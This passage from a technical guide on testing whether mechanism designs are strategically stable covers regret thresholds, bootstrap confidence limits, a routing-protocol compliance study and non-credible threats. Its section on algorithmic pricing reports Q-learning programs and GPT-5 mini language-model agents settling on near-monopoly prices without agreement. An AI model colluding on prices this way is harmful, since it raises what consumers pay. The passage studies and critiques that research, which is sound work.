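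The pass is correct if players ignore gains of 0.02 a round. If they don't, cooperation can unravel. Once both players defect in round 100, each can gain another 2 by defecting from round 99 onwards, then from round 98, and so on back to round 1. Each step gains a player at most 2, but once both defect in every round, each earns 100 instead of 300.

Measuring regret per round can hide a gain. In the example, total regret is 2 however long the game lasts, but regret per round is 0.2 over 10 rounds and 0.002 over 1,000. A tester could push the gain from almost any one-off cheat below a per-round threshold by simulating a longer game. If the cost of switching is a one-off, the tester should compare it with the total gain.

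A gain can also look small because it comes late. Mailath and colleagues study a similar game in which later payoffs count for less. In the strategy profile, both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for good. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 a round, and the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, a gain of 1 in round 100 is worth only about 0.006 at the start, so the profile passes at a threshold of 0.01. But a player who reaches round 100 gains the full 1. When Mailath and colleagues measure each gain at the moment of the choice, the only approximate equilibrium for any threshold below 1 is to defect throughout. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) applies both ways of measuring to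 players who differ in patience and in how much they gain by defecting. The same deviation can then be within the threshold for one player and above it for the other.

Participants in a real system can change their software midway, so the tester should check for gains from switching late by starting some simulations near the end, or just before any event after which cheating has no consequences.

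### Pass, fail or undecided

Once τ is fixed, the tester puts confidence limits on the gain from each deviation and applies three rules:

- If the lower limit for some deviation is above τ, the design fails.
- If the upper limits for all the deviations are at most τ, the design passes over the policies searched.
- Otherwise the test is undecided.

The table applies them to a lone cheat in the backup game, assuming that audits fall in exactly one simulated month in ten.

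| Months simulated | 95% limits on the gain | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.38 to 1.38 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.22 to 0.78 | Fail | Undecided | Pass |
| 10,000 | 0.41 to 0.59 | Fail | Undecided | Pass |

The middle column stays undecided because the true gain is exactly 0.5, equal to the threshold. When the gain is very close to the threshold, no practical number of runs will give a verdict, so the tester needs to set a cap. If the test reaches the cap without a verdict, the tester should report "undecided" and give the interval. The designer may then prefer to change the design, for example by auditing slightly more often.

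When a tester checks many deviations, the confidence limits used to fail a design need a correction for the number of deviations, but those used to pass it do not. A tester can wrongly fail a design if chance raises any one of the lower limits above τ, so with ten deviations and a permitted error of 5%, each one-sided lower limit should have 99.5% confidence. If some deviation does gain more than τ, the tester can wrongly pass the design only if that deviation's upper limit falls below τ. With ordinary 95% upper limits, the chance of this is at most 5%, however many other deviations there are. Checking repeatedly as the runs accumulate raises both risks and needs the corrections described for progressive sampling.

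Testers often report instead that they found no statistically significant gain, and treat this as a pass. With 100 months in the backup game, an exact one-sided test at the 5% level detects the gain from cheating only if audits fall in seven or fewer of those months, which happens about 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, the tester finds no significant gain, even though cheating yields 5% more than following. With fewer runs, the test misses the gain even more often. In the top row of the table, for example, the interval includes zero, so the gain is not significant, but the interval also includes a gain of 1.38.

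Wiedenbeck and colleagues automated the three-way rule with a single 95% interval for regret. Their procedure accepts a profile if the whole interval is at or below the threshold, rejects it if the whole interval is above it, and otherwise runs more simulations. In artificial games, it gave the right answer at least 97% of the time.

The credit network was much harder. At a threshold of 0.2, the procedure was still undecided on 710 of 1,000 candidates after using all 2,644 observations of each profile. At 0.05, its overall accuracy was 97.4%, mostly because 904 of the candidates were above the threshold. Of the 96 that should have passed, it left 84 undecided and wrongly rejected the other 12. The accuracy figure counts a best guess for each undecided candidate, which a stability test shouldn't make.

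### Bootstrapping regret

The tester still needs confidence limits for regret. The usual formula for an average doesn't apply, because regret is the largest of several gains. The advance bounds from the section on simulation runs are valid but often very wide. *Bootstrapping* uses the recorded payoffs themselves to estimate how much the result could have varied. Wiedenbeck and colleagues do it as follows:

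1. Keep the payoff from every run, not just the averages.
2. For each profile with *m* runs, draw *m* of its recorded payoffs at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some payoffs will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the drawn payoffs to make a new payoff table, and calculate the target's regret in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and sort the resulting regrets. The 95th percentile is a 95% upper limit on regret. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a two-sided 95% interval.

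If the tester used shared random seeds, step 2 should draw run numbers and use the same ones for every profile, because separate draws lose the benefit of sharing seeds. Suppose five runs of the target earned 10, 12, 8, 11 and 9, and a deviation with the same seeds earned 11, 12, 9, 11 and 10. The deviation gains 0.6 on average and never earns less than the target in any run. Drawing runs 2, 2, 4, 1 and 5 for both gives averages of 10.8 and 11.2, a gain of 0.4. If the tester keeps those draws for the target but draws runs 3, 5, 1, 3 and 4 for the deviation, the deviation averages 10.0 and appears to lose 0.8.

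In their survey, Wellman and colleagues bootstrap the small two-bidder auction for which the advance error bound with 20 samples per profile was about 5.63. In the equilibrium they found in the table, each bidder offers 0.3 with probability 0.35 and 0.7 otherwise. This profile had a regret of 0.14 in the first resampled table. Over 50 resamples, its regret had a mean of 0.24, a median of 0.16 and a 95% level of 0.72. Its true regret was 0.01.

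With a threshold of 1, the bootstrap supports a pass here, while the advance bound would leave the test undecided. With a threshold of 0.5, the test is undecided even with the bootstrap. The 95% level from 50 resamples also depends on just the two or three largest values. According to the documentation for egtaonline's *egta.bootstrap module*, a tool for this kind of analysis, more resamples make the limits less variable but don't make the bootstrap more accurate, which requires more simulation runs.

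### When the bootstrap misleads

Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested the method on thousands of random games whose true payoffs they knew. In the settings they tabulate with 10 or 100 samples per payoff, the true regret was below the method's 95% limit between 92% and 97% of the time. With 10 samples, the limit could be too high to be useful. In one type of game with payoffs from 0 to 100, the average limit for pure equilibria was 34.4 with 10 samples and 1.5 with 100.

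Very small samples made the method overconfident. When sampling stopped after about five runs per profile, the 95% limit covered the true regret only about 90% of the time. Calibration was also worse when the noise was far larger than the differences between payoffs. It was less accurate in the credit network than in the random games, and improved less with more data. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because they had only one such game.

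A bootstrap also can't produce events that aren't in the data. If ten simulated months contain no audit, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap fails in the same way as intervals based on the normal distribution. The tester can check for this by counting how often each rare event that matters, such as an audit or a crash, has occurred. If any has occurred fewer than a few dozen times, the tester should run more simulations or use the event's known frequency to correct the averages.

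The evidence on bootstrap intervals in general is less favourable. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, warns that these intervals tend to be too narrow and may cover the true value less often than stated. The paper still uses them, but only to estimate the minimum number of samples an experiment needs. Wiedenbeck and colleagues' tests are more relevant to regret, but they include only profiles found by solving an estimated table, not targets a designer chose in advance. So a tester can use the bootstrap for routine decisions, but should check a pass against the advance bounds when a wrong pass would be very harmful.

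Neither kind of interval covers policies missing from the list.

### What to report

In the routing study, Wellman and colleagues list the number of policies and profiles they covered, the number of runs, the thresholds and the minimum number of samples for each verdict. A full report of a stability test should state:

- who the players and roles are, how many there are, which participants followed a fixed script, and any player reduction
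- what the payoff includes, in what units and over what period, and which known costs or opportunities the simulator leaves out
- the target profile, and which other policies count as compliant
- the threshold for each role, the reason for it, and whether the tester chose it before seeing results
- every policy tried by hand, and for each search, the method, the settings it could change, the training budget, the number of seeds, and how much of the gain from planted weaknesses it found
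- the number of runs for each profile, whether they shared seeds, the rule for stopping, and the correction for checking many deviations or checking repeatedly
- the estimated gain from the best deviation in each role, with confidence limits from fresh runs and the method used to calculate them
- the verdict, including "undecided" where it applies, with the largest compliant and non-compliant gains reported separately.

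For the backup game with audits two months in ten, the main finding could read: "The design fails. An operator who keeps no files and copies them back for each audit earns 1.0 a month more than one who follows the policy (95% limits 0.9 to 1.1, from 1,600 fresh simulated months). The threshold was 0.5 a month, based on the cost of installing a published cheat." If the tester had tried only the two original policies, the report would have to read: "The design passes against one alternative, deleting the files and paying the fines. We did not search for others."

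## A complete test of a network protocol

The backup game has one kind of operator and a handful of policies. A real protocol can have thousands of participants in several roles and far more policies than anyone can simulate, so the analyst has to compromise at nearly every step described so far. Wellman and colleagues describe their study of introduction-based routing in enough detail to show where they compromised and how much it affects their conclusions.

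### What introduction-based routing asks of each node

On the ordinary internet, an attacker can keep trying to break into a computer until an attempt succeeds, and the failures cost it almost nothing. The designers of introduction-based routing wanted each failure to cost the attacker some of its future connections. Uttecht (2017), in *Safety on Untrusted Network Devices (SOUND)*, the final report on a US military research project that built on the protocol, describes how two nodes connect:

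1. The requester asks a node it is already connected to for an introduction.
2. That node, the introducer, sends an offer to the target.
3. If the target accepts, it tells the introducer.
4. The introducer tells the requester that the connection is open.

The introducer can refuse to make the offer, and the target can refuse to accept it. Either end can close the connection later and send the introducer feedback about the other. Each node keeps private reputation scores. Misbehaviour lowers the scores of the culprit and the nodes that introduced it, and a node with a poor enough reputation can no longer get introductions.

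In the simulated networks, the root nodes all connect to one another, each internet provider connects to two root nodes, and each client and server connects to one provider. A client may need four introductions to reach a server. Its provider introduces it to a root node, that root node introduces it to another, the second root node introduces it to the server's provider, and that provider introduces it to the server.

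Clients and servers should refuse or close connections to nodes with bad reputations, and report attacks. Providers and root nodes should take those reports into account and stop introducing the attackers. A node may lose a valuable connection by refusing it, but clients and servers under attack get protection in return. Providers and root nodes benefit only indirectly, since nobody attacks them in these simulations.

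A simulated client sends an average of 330 messages per run, each to a random server. Each attacker picks one target, and 5% of its messages to that target are attacks. The target detects 90% of the attacks, and 30% of the undetected ones succeed, so about 3% of all attacks succeed if nobody blocks the attacker. The target also mistakes one harmless message in a thousand for an attack. Other nodes, called reputation attackers, send false reports about chosen victims. Cutting nodes off after a single report would therefore punish honest nodes, but ignoring reports would leave attackers connected.

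The protocol lets each node decide how to strike this balance, so Wellman and colleagues defined compliance as a region of settings. Al-Bayaty and Kreidl (2013), in *On optimal decisions in an introduction-based reputation protocol*, proved for a simplified model that the best rule for keeping or closing a connection is a reputation threshold, as the protocol prescribes. A node could still fail to comply by not reporting attacks or by introducing every node that asks.

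### The three networks

Wellman and colleagues started with the largest network and then studied two smaller ones. The node counts in the table exclude attackers.

| | Large | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4,956 | 633 | 2,045 |
| Clients | 4,851 | 594 | 1,980 |
| Servers | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| Providers | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| Root nodes | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Attackers | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Reputation attackers | 49 | 16 | 30 |
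| Targets of attacks | Servers | Clients and servers | Clients and servers |
| Players after reduction | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Client nodes per client player | 1,617 | 198 | 990 |
| Regret threshold τ | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Minimum runs per profile, first look | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Minimum runs per profile, to confirm | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Policies listed, all roles | 25 | 37 | 29 |
| Of these, found by the search | 9 | 21 | 21 |
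| Profiles simulated | 7,808 (36%) | 61,272 (2%) | 2,515 (23%) |
| Simulation runs | 778,000 | 2,566,000 | 54,000 |

They used hierarchical reduction, in which each player in the reduced game sets the policy for a block of nodes and earns the block's average payoff. In the large network, three players represent the clients, one represents the servers, one represents the providers and one represents the root nodes.

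Payoffs generally exceeded 100,000 (over a million for clients and servers), so even the highest threshold, 100, is at most about 0.1% of a node's payoff. Wellman and colleagues don't explain why the thresholds differ between networks.

A run of the large network takes about ten minutes on one processor, and the time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes. The runs in the table would therefore have taken one processor about 21 years. Wellman and colleagues did them on a university computing cluster between May 2012 and May 2013.

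### Two loops

The *inner loop* looks for equilibria among the policies already on the list. It finds every set of policies for which it has simulated all the profiles, and solves each as a small game. Its solver, *replicator dynamics*, starts from a mixture of policies and repeatedly shifts probability towards those that earn more than average.

If no simulation so far refutes a solution, the loop simulates any deviations from it that have not yet been simulated, with at least 40 runs for each profile in the large and small networks. It then increases the number of runs to 80 for each profile that makes up the solution and checks the result again. If every solution fails, the loop takes one of them, adds the policy that beat it and simulates the larger game. It stops when it has at least one confirmed equilibrium and no unresolved candidates.

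The *outer loop* looks for new policies, and this is where the study departs from an ordinary search for equilibria:

1. Take the most compliant equilibrium found so far and search for a non-compliant policy that beats it.
2. Take the least compliant equilibrium and search for a compliant policy that beats it.
3. Add any successful policy to the list and run the inner loop again.

In the backup game, the outer loop would start from the equilibrium in which both operators follow the design and look for ways to cheat, such as fetching. It would then start from the equilibrium in which both cheat and look for honest policies that earn more. These deviations are the most likely to change the answer to the designer's question, whereas replacing one compliant policy with another usually wouldn't change it. Wellman and colleagues call this directed search an exercise in due diligence because its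 aim is to overturn whichever conclusion the current equilibria support.

Each search covers one role and uses a form of local search. For the large network, it works like this:

1. Start from the policies that the role uses in the chosen equilibrium.
2. Change each setting by a small amount to make new policies, and keep the untried ones that fall on the required side of the compliance boundary. If there are none, make larger changes.
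3. Simulate each new policy as a deviation, with 15 runs per profile.
4. Raise the best five to 40 runs.
5. Restart from the best two, and stop when the highest payoff no longer rises.

The best policy joins the list only if it earns more than the role earns in the equilibrium. This happened in all nine searches for the large network, 21 of the 23 for the small one, and 21 of the 33 for the medium one. When the searches fail for every role, the loop marks the equilibrium as *closed*. Wellman and colleagues say the procedure usually runs out of time before closing every equilibrium, and they don't report which of their final equilibria were closed. An equilibrium left open has been tested only by the searches the loop had time to run.

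### Results for the large network

With a threshold of 100, the large network had many equilibria. Wellman and colleagues list the eleven with regret of at most 10, and servers use the same policy, C6, in all of them. (C means compliant, N means non-compliant, and the number is the round of the outer loop that produced the policy.) C6 was significantly better than every other server policy in the study, including the one the protocol's designers had recommended. Servers therefore had a reason to depart from the recommended settings, but C6 is also compliant.

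Compliance in the other roles varied widely. The table shows the probability that a node in each role complies, for four of the eleven equilibria. The "by role" column gives equal weight to each of the four roles, and the "by node" column gives equal weight to each node.

| Regret | Clients | Providers | Root nodes | Servers | Compliance by role | Compliance by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
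| 0.0 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 100% | 34.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.0 | 55% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 63.7% | 54.9% |
| 8.3 | 100% | 26% | 100% | 100% | 81.6% | 99.3% |
| 9.8 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 77.1% |

Compliance differs greatly between the two equilibria with a regret of 0.0. In one, no client complies and only 1.4% of all nodes do, while in the other more than half do. Wellman and colleagues conclude that nodes outside the line of attack neither gain nor lose much by complying. That is a reasonable reading of the table, but it means we can't predict from the study what the clients, who make up 98% of this network, would do.

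The result for servers is much clearer, and it makes sense, because servers are the only nodes that anyone attacks in this network.

### Results for the small network

In the small network, attackers also target clients, and clients use only compliant policies in all thirteen equilibria with a regret of 10 or less. In twelve of these, every client uses the compliant policy C11, and in the other, clients mix C11 with another compliant policy. Servers also use only compliant policies. Providers and root nodes mostly mix compliant and non-compliant ones.

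This is good evidence that being attacked makes a node comply, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Wellman and colleagues changed the size of the network and the coarseness of the player reduction along with the targets. To isolate the effect, an analyst would rerun the large network with attacks on clients and nothing else changed.

Between 96.8% and 99.8% of nodes comply in these equilibria, but the figure is this high because clients make up 94% of the nodes. If each role counts equally, compliance ranges from 55.8% to 98.3%. The protocol depends on introducers to turn attackers away, so a designer should check compliance for each role as well as the total.

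### Results for the medium network

The medium network gave a single confirmed equilibrium, and its servers don't comply even though attackers target them:

| | Clients | Providers | Root nodes | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final equilibrium | C33 | N | N6 | N4 |
| Equilibrium without C33 | C27 | N | C9 | C29 |

The policy N, without a number, ignores reputations altogether. In the final equilibrium, compliance is 96.8% by node, again because nearly all the nodes are clients, but only 25% by role.

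Wellman and colleagues give three reasons to treat this as weak evidence against their conclusion that nodes under attack comply. The first is that N4 does adjust reputations after reports and use them in its decisions. It does so by less than the definition of compliance requires, but they admit that they drew that line somewhat arbitrarily. This is a fair point about N4, though it applies equally to any compliant policy that falls just inside the line.

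They also point out that N4 earns a server only 22 more than the compliant policy C23, whereas a client that switched to the best non-compliant policy would lose 1,275. The server's gain is below the study's threshold of 70, is about 0.002% of a payoff of a million, and could easily be sampling error. Even with 40 runs of each profile, it would be statistically significant only if the servers' average payoff varied between runs with a standard deviation below about 50. Wellman and colleagues don't report how much it varied, and they give no confidence limits for any regret. The bootstrap method for calculating such limits came out the following year.

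By the study's standard, a server using C23 would have no good reason to switch. But compliant servers might still not be part of an equilibrium, because changing the servers' policy also changes what the other roles earn.

Their last reason is that the result depends on C33, a client policy that the outer loop found in its final round. Without C33, the only equilibrium has compliant clients, servers and root nodes. This weakens the evidence both for and against compliance. The search had clearly not settled when it stopped, since a single new client policy changed the verdict for two other roles, and nobody knows what a 34th round would have done.

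The gain that put C33 on the list may also be overstated, as it may be for any policy that wins a search. In the search for the medium network, each new policy got only 10 runs per profile, and the best five got 20. The simulation system stores results and counts them towards later requests, so any lucky runs that helped C33 win the search also went into the payoff table. The final check required at least 40 runs of the equilibrium itself, but an unbiased estimate would have meant discarding the earlier runs.

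### One player for 1,617 nodes

The conclusions for all three networks depend on hierarchical reduction, which doesn't measure what one node gains by switching alone. In the large network, 1,617 nodes change policy at once when a client player switches, and all 49 servers change when the server player switches.

This probably makes compliance look more attractive than it is, as it did in the pool of 25 backup operators. A lone server that stops reporting attacks avoids the burden of reporting and still benefits from the other servers' reports. If all 49 stop, there are no reports to benefit from, so the server player in the reduced game may keep reporting even when each server on its own has a reason to stop.

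The size of this error depends on which part of the protocol a node abandons. A server that refuses connections from nodes with bad reputations mostly protects itself, so the reduction should cause little error. Reports and careful introductions mainly protect others, so the finding that servers comply is more convincing for refusing connections than for sending reports.

The finding that providers often don't comply is less vulnerable to this objection. If a block of providers prefers the non-compliant policy even though it bears part of the resulting damage, a single provider has even less reason to comply. This strengthens the case for Wellman and colleagues' suggestion to give providers extra incentives.

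Deviation-preserving reduction would have avoided the problem. It needs at least two players in every role, one to switch and one to represent the rest, so the reduced game for the large network would have needed at least eight players. Wellman and colleagues could also have kept their reduced games and tested deviations by a single player from each equilibrium in the full network, as Brinkman later did for financial markets.

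That check takes many more simulation runs, because one server's payoff is much noisier than the average payoff of 30. If payoffs vary independently, estimating a lone server's payoff to the same precision takes about 30 times as many runs, and estimating a lone client's payoff in the medium network takes about 990 times as many. An analyst can reduce the number of runs by using shared random seeds or by accepting a threshold higher than 0.01% of a node's payoff.

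### How much of the game the search covered

Wellman and colleagues simulated between 2% and 36% of the possible profiles. The missing profiles matter mainly because the search may have missed some equilibria. They matter less for the equilibria it confirmed, because the inner loop simulates every listed deviation before confirming one. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that their solver can also fail to find an equilibrium that exists.

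Wellman and colleagues state that full compliance is never an equilibrium. This is true of every equilibrium they found, but 98% of the small network's profiles were missing, and a fully compliant equilibrium could be among them. They have a plausible explanation for why there might not be one. Once enough nodes comply, the network is safe, and the remaining nodes can stop complying without harming their own service.

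A designer cares more about how much a node would gain by deviating when every other node complies. The study doesn't report this figure, because it searched for equilibria instead of testing a fixed target. Payoffs are above 100,000, so a gain of 200 would be at most 0.2%, but it would be enough for the protocol to fail at all three thresholds. A designer who believes that nobody would rewrite their software for 0.2% could still accept the protocol.

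The listed policies were also a small sample, with seven to ten per role in the small network. The local search that added policies to the list changes one setting at a time, so it can miss a cheat that requires two changes together, such as keeping nothing and fetching in the backup game.

Wellman and colleagues reply that they need to know only whether each node's behaviour is consistent with the protocol, not exactly what it will do, and that a restricted search can answer this coarser question. They add that preliminary evidence suggests their conclusions about compliance are more stable than those about particular policies. The results for nodes under attack in the large and small networks support this. In the small network, for example, the server policy varies but is always compliant. The medium network's results don't support it, because one new policy there changed root nodes and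 servers from compliant to non-compliant.

### Changes during the study

Wellman and colleagues adjusted the order of the search steps, some thresholds and other parameters while analysing the large network and when they began work on the small one. They also scheduled many of the large network's simulations by hand, to refine payoff estimates and speed up the inner loop. They disclose all of this, and some tuning is unavoidable in a new method. But analysts who adjust a search after seeing results can end up looking harder for the answers they expect.

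For the medium network, the researchers fixed the parameters in advance and automated everything. Its results are the least exposed to this problem, but they rest on the least data, only 54,000 runs against more than 2.5 million for the small network. The medium network is also the one where servers don't comply. Running the final procedure again on all three networks, with the same threshold and the same number of runs per profile, would show whether this noncompliance is real.

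### Whether partial compliance is enough

Wellman and colleagues conclude that the compliance they found is enough to meet the protocol's security aims. Earlier simulations had shown that the network resists attacks well when every node complies, but the study reports no attack success rates for its equilibria, so readers can't check the claim. The claim is most doubtful for the large network, where compliance falls to about 1% of nodes in some of the equilibria. Measuring the success rate would have taken little extra work, because the simulator already generates the attacks and determines which succeed.

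Uttecht later went further, writing that simulations and game-theoretic analyses give evidence that widespread use of restrictive introduction and acceptance policies is "strategically stable". The 2013 results support this for clients and servers deciding whether to accept a connection while under attack, but much less for introductions. Providers and root nodes make all the introductions in the simulated networks, and they often chose non-compliant policies.

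The military project later demonstrated its system to the US Pacific Command and in laboratories that reproduce navy ships' control systems. On a ship's network, a single organisation can choose the software for every node, so it can impose the introducers' policies instead of relying on their incentives.

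## Policies that punish and adapt over time

Introduction-based routing and BitTorrent's tit-for-tat rule both punish participants who misbehave. A payoff table can show that such a rule deters cheating. But each entry is the average result of policies played from start to finish, so the table doesn't show what players would want to do after somebody had cheated, or whether they would benefit from punishing the cheater.

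### A threat that nobody would carry out

Suppose one company, the incumbent, sells all the storage in a town, and a newcomer is considering opening there. The incumbent's designed policy is to start a price war if the newcomer enters, and the newcomer's policy is to stay out. The table lists the newcomer's payoff first.

| | Incumbent fights any entry | Incumbent shares the market |
|---|---|---|
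| **Newcomer stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| **Newcomer enters** | −2, 1 | 4, 5 |

The newcomer would lose 2 by entering if the incumbent fights. The incumbent earns 10 under either policy, because nobody enters. The regret is zero, so the target passes at any threshold. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would earn 1 by fighting and 5 by sharing, so game theorists call the threat to fight *non-credible*. A newcomer who expected the incumbent to choose the more profitable response would enter and earn 4.

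The test misses this because it covers only the target and the profiles one switch away, and the profile with payoffs of 4 and 5 is two switches away. Even the full table doesn't show whether the threat is credible, because it doesn't show when the incumbent chooses. The same payoffs also describe a game in which the incumbent installs pricing software in advance and can't change it after entry, which makes the threat credible. The tester therefore has to find out whether participants can switch off a punishment once it is due.

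A change elsewhere in a design can also affect whether a threat is credible. Suppose the backup software deletes a partner's files for good if the partner ever cheats. With audits one month in ten, retaliating costs an operator 1.5 a month in fines and saves 2 in storage, so the operator would be willing to do it. With audits two months in ten, the fines rise to 3, so retaliating costs the operator 1 a month more than storing the files.

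### Subgame perfection and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A *subgame* is everything that can still happen from some point in a game, provided that all the players know they have reached that part of it. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision after entry starts a subgame, and its best choice there is to share. The newcomer expects this and enters, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the newcomer to enter and the incumbent to share.

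The original target has a regret of 0 in the whole game and 4 in the subgame after entry. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) measures how far a profile is from subgame perfection by its *worst-case subgame regret*, the largest regret in any subgame.

Subgame perfection is less useful when players can't see everything that has happened. Suppose the newcomer can open with a small or a large launch, and the incumbent sees only that the newcomer has entered. Fighting still earns the incumbent 1 and costs the newcomer 2, while sharing earns the incumbent 5 against a small launch and 3 against a large one. Because the incumbent doesn't know which launch it faces, its decision no longer starts a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium that relies on the empty threat to fight counts as subgame perfect.

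*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* rules out this threat by adding beliefs. An *information set* is a group of points in the game that a player can't tell apart, and the player assigns a probability to each point. At every information set, the player's strategy must be the best available given those probabilities. The incumbent earns at least 3 by sharing, whatever it believes about the launch, so no belief can justify fighting.

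Beliefs also have to fit the strategies. If the newcomer launches small three times as often as large, the incumbent must believe that a launch is small with probability 0.75. If the newcomer never enters, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the incumbent should believe after an entry, and game theorists have proposed several ways to specify such beliefs. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* uses Giacomo Bonanno's definition, which requires a single plausibility ranking of all possible histories that agrees with both the strategies and the beliefs. For example, if the newcomer would launch small if it entered, an incumbent surprised by an entry can't believe that the launch is large.

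### Would firms choose software that colludes?

Firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level, and the usual explanation is that each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs using *Q-learning* can learn to set high prices in simulated markets. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. After every round, it updates the estimate for the price it chose.

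Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, point out that Calvano's programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to settle and that both had the same settings. Competing firms have no obvious reason to match settings, so Luo and colleagues asked whether firms would still collude if each chose software in its own interest.

#### The policies and the table

They ran 500 training games between pairs of Q-learning programs, which gave them 1,000 trained policies. They then sorted the policies by how much they earned with their training partner and how much they earned against an opponent that plays the best response to them:

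- *Less colluding* policies earn little with their partner but resist exploitation moderately well.
- *Colluding* policies earn a lot with their partner but are easy to exploit.
- *Robust colluding* policies earn a lot against both.

A firm chooses a category and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, which sets how quickly the program adapts after deployment. The firm can also choose an untrained program that starts from random estimates and learns at a rate of 0.5, which brings the total to ten options.

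To fill the table, Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each option and simulated every pairing from 100 random starting points. They repeated this 40 times with new draws, so each entry averages 4,000 runs. If a draw gave both firms the same policy, or two policies that had trained together, the researchers drew again. Each run lasts 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

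As with the backup operators' disk costs, a firm that knows which policy it has drawn may gain more by switching than these averages show.

#### Which policies survive

The table shows the mixed equilibria that Luo and colleagues report, with the learning rate after each category. A higher cost is a disadvantage.

| Production costs | Rounds | Policies in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Colluding 0.5 (49%), robust 0.05 (28%), robust 0.005 (13%), robust 0.5 (10%) |
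| 1 and 1 | 3,000 | Robust 0.005 (83%), less colluding 0.5 (17%) |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 10,000 | Robust 0.005 (53%), less colluding 0.005 (23%), colluding 0.5 (17%), colluding 0.005 (8%) |
| 1 and 0.8 | 10,000 | High-cost firm: robust 0.005 (76%), colluding 0.005 (24%). Low-cost firm: less colluding 0.005 (91%), less colluding 0.5 (9%) |

With costs of 1 each, competitive pricing earns each firm 0.22 a round and monopoly pricing earns 0.34. The game also has a pure equilibrium in which both firms use the colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5. Profits there reach about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with about 50% in the mixed equilibrium.

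This pure equilibrium holds by a very small margin. Each firm earns 0.28 in the payoff table and, to two decimal places, would still earn 0.28 if it switched to any of four other options. One of these, the robust policy with a learning rate of 0.05, would cut the rival's profit to 0.24. A firm can therefore remove most of its rival's gain from colluding while losing almost nothing itself.

High prices alone don't show that a pair of policies is an equilibrium. Two untrained programs playing each other earn 0.29 each, more than the firms earn in the pure equilibrium. But a firm that switched to the colluding policy with a learning rate of 0.5 would earn 0.31, so neither firm would want to keep the untrained program.

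When Luo and colleagues tried learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the equilibrium changed to a mixture of robust policies, but collusion remained at about 40%. The result for the level of collusion is therefore more reliable than the result for which policies make up the equilibrium.

Unequal costs made a much bigger difference. The low-cost firm has more to gain from undercutting, so it chooses policies that price competitively. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, whereas Calvano and colleagues found 76% with unequal costs but identical learning settings. Luo and colleagues' conclusion is a little too strong, because the firms in the main pairing earn 0.19 and 0.36, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 under competition. That is about a quarter of the way to monopoly profits, though the low-cost firm gets most of the gain.

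#### Other algorithms

The results also depend on which algorithms are on the list. UCB, a learning method that favours prices that have earned well or have rarely been tried, colluded more than Q-learning when every option used UCB. But when Luo and colleagues added the untrained Q-learning program, it received 48% of the probability in the mixed equilibrium, even though trained Q-learning policies exploit it easily. The UCB policies had looked stable only because no option on their list could exploit them.

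They also tested six versions of the language model GPT-5 mini over 50 rounds, with four possible prices. Each version had a different combination of strategic advice and past play in its prompt. Two versions formed equilibria with near-monopoly profits. One had been shown past play against tit-for-tat, and the other past play against a robust colluding policy. Without any history or advice, the model mostly chose the competitive price, so a firm that gives its model such a history contributes to the collusion.

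#### What this means for claims of collusion

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs. Their equilibria are therefore stable when firms choose software once, before trading starts. The results don't show that a firm would keep its software after a rival undercut it, when switching might earn it more.

Still, the study is good evidence that firms with similar costs can each choose software that ends up colluding, without any agreement between them. It is much weaker evidence that collusion is the normal result, because collusion shrinks with unequal costs, a shorter horizon or more pessimistic starting estimates. Mixing types of algorithm can also reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar language models colluded readily, but a language model and a Q-learning program failed to coordinate.

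*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose in local duopolies where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The paper proposes adding a penalty to each program's learning rule that targets the threats that sustain collusion. Given Luo and colleagues' results, it is unclear how well this penalty would work on policies that collude without credible threats.

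### Keeping the empirical game as a tree

An analyst can store the empirical game as a tree to record when players move and what they know. Each branch is a choice or a chance event, and each path ends in an estimated payoff. The analyst can then solve for a subgame perfect or perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

With a tree, the tester can also make better use of the same simulation runs. In the entry game, suppose the tester runs each profile 100 times and the incumbent's payoff is noisy. The table has separate averages for the two profiles in which the newcomer stays out, so the incumbent might appear to gain by changing its policy purely by chance. In a tree, both profiles follow the same path, so the tester pools the 200 runs and the estimated gain is exactly zero.

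Pooling also helps with chance events. In the backup game, audits don't depend on what the operators do, so runs of all four profiles help estimate how often they happen. With 100 months per profile and an audit every ten months on average, pooling cuts the standard error of the estimated payoff to a lone cheat from 0.45 to about 0.23. Konicki and colleagues report that in their earlier work, modelling even a little of a game's sequence of moves and information made the empirical game significantly more accurate than a table.

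#### Growing the tree

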